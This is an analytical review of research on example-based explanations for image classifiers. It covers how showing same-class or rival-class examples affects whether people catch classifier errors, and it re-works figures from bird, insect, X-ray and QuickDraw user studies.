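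If people kept the same rates with a classifier that was right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower their correct predictions from 80% to 75%. With a classifier that was right about 64% of the time, the explanations would make no overall difference. People might become less suspicious after working with a more accurate classifier, so the real loss could be smaller. Whether catching more errors is worth the extra false alarms also depends on how much harm a missed error does. A hospital might accept several false alarms to catch one wrong diagnosis, but someone sorting holiday photographs probably would not.

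## Whether an example from another class helps

A same-class example can show that a suggestion is plausible, but not that it is more plausible than the alternatives. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a seabird "Caspian tern", and the closest stored photograph of a Caspian tern looks very similar. The user still doesn't know whether a photograph of an elegant tern would look even more similar. If it would, the label is probably wrong.

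An example from another class lets people compare the suggestion with an alternative. In a problem with only two classes, such as whether a drinker is over the limit, the program can show the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the most similar case from the other class. With 200 species of bird, each suggestion has 199 alternatives, so the program also has to select which ones to show.

### One example from each likely class

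Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, chose as rivals the species to which the classifier gave the highest probabilities. For each of these species, their program shows the training photograph whose activations near the end of the network are closest to the query's. The researchers call these photographs probable-class nearest neighbours.

They also used the photographs to correct the classifier. A second network compares the query with each example and estimates the probability that the two birds belong to the same species. The program multiplies this score by the classifier's original probability and picks the species with the highest product. In one of the paper's examples, the bird is a lazuli bunting:

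| Species | Classifier's probability | Comparison score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 57% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue grosbeak | 24% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli bunting | 16% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The classifier alone would have answered "indigo bunting", but the comparison corrects this. The comparison step raised accuracy across the test photographs from 85.8% to 88.6%. It also answers part of Dodge's objection about soundness, because the comparison with each example helps determine the final label. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't explain where the original probabilities came from.

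The researchers then tested the examples on 60 people from their university who were not bird experts. Each person saw 30 photographs with the program's top label and decided whether to accept or reject it. With each photograph, 33 people also saw the five nearest photographs of the predicted species, while the other 27 saw one photograph from each of the five most probable species, including the predicted one.

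| | Five examples from the predicted class | One example from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| All labels judged correctly | 54.55% | 64.58% |

People who saw rival species caught more than twice as many errors, but they also rejected more correct labels. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The 95% intervals, calculated from the standard deviations in the paper, are roughly 19 to 35 percentage points for the increase in wrong labels caught and 5 to 17 points for the increase in correct labels rejected.

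Seeing pictures from a rival class must have helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, not just made them more suspicious. People who saw these pictures rejected 49% of the wrong labels. If the same-class group had rejected extra labels at random until it accepted right labels as often as the other group did, it would have rejected about 32% of the wrong ones.

The overall gain of ten points is slightly too high, though. By chance, 53% of the labels judged by the same-class group were wrong, compared with 50% in the other group, and wrong labels were much harder to judge. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels in both groups, the gain would be about eight points. The study also had no group without examples, so the examples from rival classes may have helped people, or may only have spared them the harm done by five pictures of the wrong bird. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier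 experiment with the same collection of birds in which people who saw same-class examples accepted 81.5% of wrong labels, so the harm seems to be real.

### The price of extra doubt

About half the labels in this experiment were wrong, but the program is normally wrong about 11% of the time. The table applies the two groups' rates to 1,000 labels with the normal share of errors.

| | Same-class examples | Examples from five classes |
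|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted | 89 | 58 |
| Right labels rejected | 80 | 179 |
| Correct decisions | 831 | 763 |

With the rival examples, people would catch 31 more errors but reject 99 more correct labels. Someone who accepted every label would be right 886 times, more often than either group. So the rival examples improved decisions in the experiment but could easily make them worse in ordinary use.

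The point at which the rivals start to pay can be calculated. They add 27.0 percentage points to the rejection of wrong labels and take 11.2 from the acceptance of right ones. If *w* is the share of labels that are wrong, the gain exceeds the loss when

$$27.0\,w>11.2\,(1-w),\qquad\text{or}\quad w>0.29$$

By this estimate, rival examples would raise accuracy only if the classifier were wrong more than 29% of the time. They could still be worth showing with a better classifier if some mistakes matter more than others. At the normal error rate, missing a wrong label would have to matter about 3.2 times as much as rejecting a right one.

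All of this assumes that people would keep the same rates with a more reliable program, which they might not.

A designer could also show rivals only for labels where the program has low confidence. Suppose it has high confidence in 80 of 100 labels, four of which are wrong, and low confidence in the other 20, eight of which are wrong. At the rates from the experiment, people who saw only same-class examples would make about 82.7 correct decisions. Showing them rivals for the 20 low-confidence labels would raise that to 83.6. Accepting the 80 high-confidence labels automatically and showing rivals for the rest would help more, giving about 89.5 correct decisions, compared with 88 for accepting everything.

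*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that the program present reasons against its own prediction when the user's trust is high, because people are most likely to accept an error then. The paper cites earlier findings that evidence for alternatives reduces overreliance compared with explanations that only support the prediction. It hypothesizes that showing this evidence only when trust is high would reduce overreliance without an equal rise in underreliance.

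Helping people catch errors doesn't have to make them doubt right answers more. In the experiment on Kannada digits, Ford and Keane found that typical examples of the predicted class made people more critical of wrong classifications and left their ratings of right ones almost unchanged. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.003). Typical examples might offer some of the benefit of examples from rival classes while raising less doubt about right answers, but none of these experiments compared the two directly.

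### When the right class is not on the screen

The comparison works best if the right answer is among the classes shown, as it always is in a two-class problem. With many classes, whether it is shown depends on how highly the classifier ranks it when its first choice is wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues report how often the right class was among the most probable ones for three classifiers, before any correction by the second network. For birds, the right species came first for 85.9% of photographs and was among the first five for 97.5%. The second figure consists mostly of photographs that the classifier got right, but rivals matter most for the 14.1% that it got wrong. The right species was among the first five for 82% of those errors (11.6 of the 14.1 percentage points). The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of classes.

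| Classes shown, including the predicted one | Birds | Cars | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 63% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 78% | 80% |
| 5 | 82% | 88% | 91% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 96% |

A bird app that showed only one alternative to its suggested species would therefore leave out the right species in about half of its errors. The user could still reject the suggestion, perhaps because neither picture fits. But if the suggested species looks more like the bird than the alternative does, the comparison gives the user another reason to accept the wrong label.

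Showing more classes covers more errors but takes more effort. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments, most of them with tables of data instead of images, on explanations that use a contrasting outcome. In one, people who had to predict a model's output took longer on tasks with such explanations, found them harder and made more mistakes. But in another, which used a simulated drink-driving app, contrasting explanations helped people predict the app's output more than causal explanations or no explanation did.

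### Two examples and no suggestion

A designer can also show the nearest example from each class and hide the classifier's answer. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) call this neutral decision support in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*. People decide for themselves, so they can't follow a wrong suggestion from the classifier.

The researchers tried this with photographs of butterflies and moths, and with chest X-rays that were normal or showed pneumonia. An ordinary network is trained to separate classes, not to judge similarity as people do, so two moths that look nothing alike can have similar activations. The researchers suspected that such a network would therefore choose poor examples.

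To correct this, they collected human judgements of similarity. Online workers saw a reference image and two others, and chose the one that looked more like the reference. The researchers gathered 4,000 such judgements for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays. They then trained a network to classify the images and to agree with the judgements, giving equal weight to both aims. For each judgement, the network received a penalty of

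$$\max\big(d(r,x^+)-d(r,x^-)+1,\;0\big)$$

Here *d* is the network's distance, *r* is the reference, *x*⁺ is the image that the worker chose, and *x*⁻ is the other image. If the network puts the chosen image at a distance of 2 and the other at 2.5, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is zero when the chosen image is closer by at least 1.

Each display in the table had 30 participants, none of whom knew what the classifier had predicted. The percentages are their accuracy.

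| Examples shown | Insects | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest in each class, ordinary network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random in each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest in each class, network trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Nearest in the predicted class, furthest in the other, ordinary network | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Nearest in the predicted class, furthest in the other, network trained on human judgements | 97.8% | 90.0% |

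With the ordinary network's nearest examples, people did little better than chance at telling butterflies from moths, and they did significantly better with random examples. Yet the network classified 97.5% of the insects correctly. An example from another class can therefore seriously mislead people if it is chosen by the wrong measure of similarity. If the nearest butterfly looks more like the pictured moth than the nearest moth does, a sensible person will choose "butterfly".

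Most of the improvement seems to have come from better examples from another class. When Liu and colleagues asked people to compare the two networks' same-class examples for the insects, they judged the new network's example closer only 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For the X-rays, the preference was even smaller and not significant. Differences this small can hardly explain a rise from 60.5% to 95.3%.

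The last two rows of the table support this interpretation. With the ordinary network, replacing the nearest rival with the furthest one raised accuracy on the insects by 19 points, even though the example from the predicted class was chosen the same way. The furthest rival looks so unlike the query that people tend to pick the predicted class, which is nearly always right.

Liu and colleagues call this arrangement persuasive and advise against it. When the prediction is wrong, it shows people the least similar member of the correct class, which hides the evidence that could have corrected them. This danger barely affects the accuracy figures because the insect test had about 40 images, and a network that is right 97.5% of the time would misclassify only one of them.

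The neutral display also withholds useful information. People who saw the better X-ray examples were right 79.1% of the time, while an ordinary classifier was right 97.3% of the time. A person with no medical training would do much better by asking for the classifier's answer. A neutral display makes more sense for someone who knows things the classifier doesn't, or who has to take responsibility for the decision, but neither was true of these participants. The experiment had no group that saw the classifier's answer and none that worked without examples, so it can't show what difference either would have made.

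### Which rival answers the user's question

The rival species in the bird experiment were the ones hardest for the classifier to rule out, but the user may have a different one in mind. Someone who thinks the bird is a gull will learn little from seeing four other terns.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested how much this choice matters when explanations are given in words. They divided 628 people into five groups. One group worked without a program's help, and a program recommended exercises to the other four. For one of these four, it explained only why its recommendation was good. For the other three, it explained why its recommendation was better than an alternative: the answer that a model of human behaviour predicted people would give, a random answer, or the answer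 the person had already given.

People who read comparisons with the predicted human answer improved their own skill significantly more than those who read one-sided explanations, and their decisions while using the program were no less accurate. They also learned more than people who read comparisons with a random answer, but that difference was only marginally significant. Comparing the recommendation with the person's own earlier answer gave similar accuracy and learning, but people felt less competent and less in control. If examples work in the same way, the best contrasting example comes from the class the user would probably have chosen, which the program may be able to guess without asking. But the experiment did not use example cases, and it measured learning only over a short period.

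The rival example could be a borderline member of its class, as the nearest unlike neighbour usually is, or a typical one. Delaney and colleagues gave 42 people images of handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, told them the right answers, and asked them to edit each image so that the network would classify it correctly. People made larger changes than the standard algorithms did, and their edited digits were closer to typical members of the right class. This suggests people explain an error by showing what the right answer normally looks like. But the participants already knew the right answer, and someone who doesn't may need a borderline case to see where one class ends and the other begins.

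An example from another class can also support the suggestion. In *AIDE* (2024), Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues sort training examples by class and by influence, an estimate of how the model's error on the query would change if the example were removed from the training data. Some examples from another class push the model towards its prediction. If the model calls an image a fish, the program might show dogs that look quite different from it, to show what a dog would have looked like. Other examples from that class resemble the query and push the model away from its prediction. A display labelled only "an example from another class" could contain either kind, though the two should affect the user's confidence in opposite ways.

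*AIDE* selects among these kinds according to what the user wants. It leaves out the opposing examples when the user believes the prediction is correct. This is reasonable for a developer who already knows the answer, but not for someone trying to find errors, because a user who wrongly believes a prediction is correct would never see the evidence against it. All 33 people in its user study agreed that contrast improved their understanding, but the study had no comparison group and did not measure anyone's decisions.

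### Lower ratings and better decisions

People may like an explanation less because it reveals a weakness. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested two kinds of example on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which people draw an object and a program tries to recognise it. Some users saw other drawings of the object they had meant to draw. For an avocado, these were the drawings that taught the system what an avocado looks like, according to *Image recognition*, a page of Microsoft design advice. Other users saw similar drawings of different objects, such as a pear or a potato.

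When the program failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw examples of the intended object felt they understood the program better and rated it as more capable. Drawings of rival objects did not always improve people's opinions of the program. Cai and colleagues suggest that these drawings sometimes exposed the program's limitations and surprised people. Delaney and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that people could see drawings from up to three rival classes at once. They also report that neither kind of example had any effect when the program had recognised the drawing.

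This result is not evidence in favour of same-class examples. The players knew what they had drawn, so the "intended object" was the right answer, which the program had missed. In the bird experiment, the equivalent example when the label is wrong is a photograph of the right species, which is shown there as a rival. The players also already knew that the program had failed, so the experiment measured how they felt about the failure, not whether they could detect it. Some gave the program more credit after seeing the avocados, though it was no more capable. A player who learned that it confuses avocados with potatoes might reasonably have thought less of it.

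Acceptance follows a similar pattern. If half the labels were right, people in the bird experiment would accept about 84% of labels after seeing same-class examples and 65% after seeing examples from a rival class. Out of every 100 labels, they would accept 13.5 fewer wrong ones and 5.6 fewer right ones, a net gain of about eight correct decisions.

Participants in the experiment did not rate how convincing the examples were. But if people call an explanation convincing when it persuades them to accept a label, examples from another class would have received lower average ratings despite this gain. The low ratings that Gates and colleagues found for opposing pairs of drinkers therefore do not rule out a similar benefit.

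The results are equally consistent with the example making people's decisions worse. If the program made its normal share of errors, the same fall in conviction would lead people to stop accepting about three wrong labels and ten right ones in every 100, leaving them with seven fewer correct decisions.
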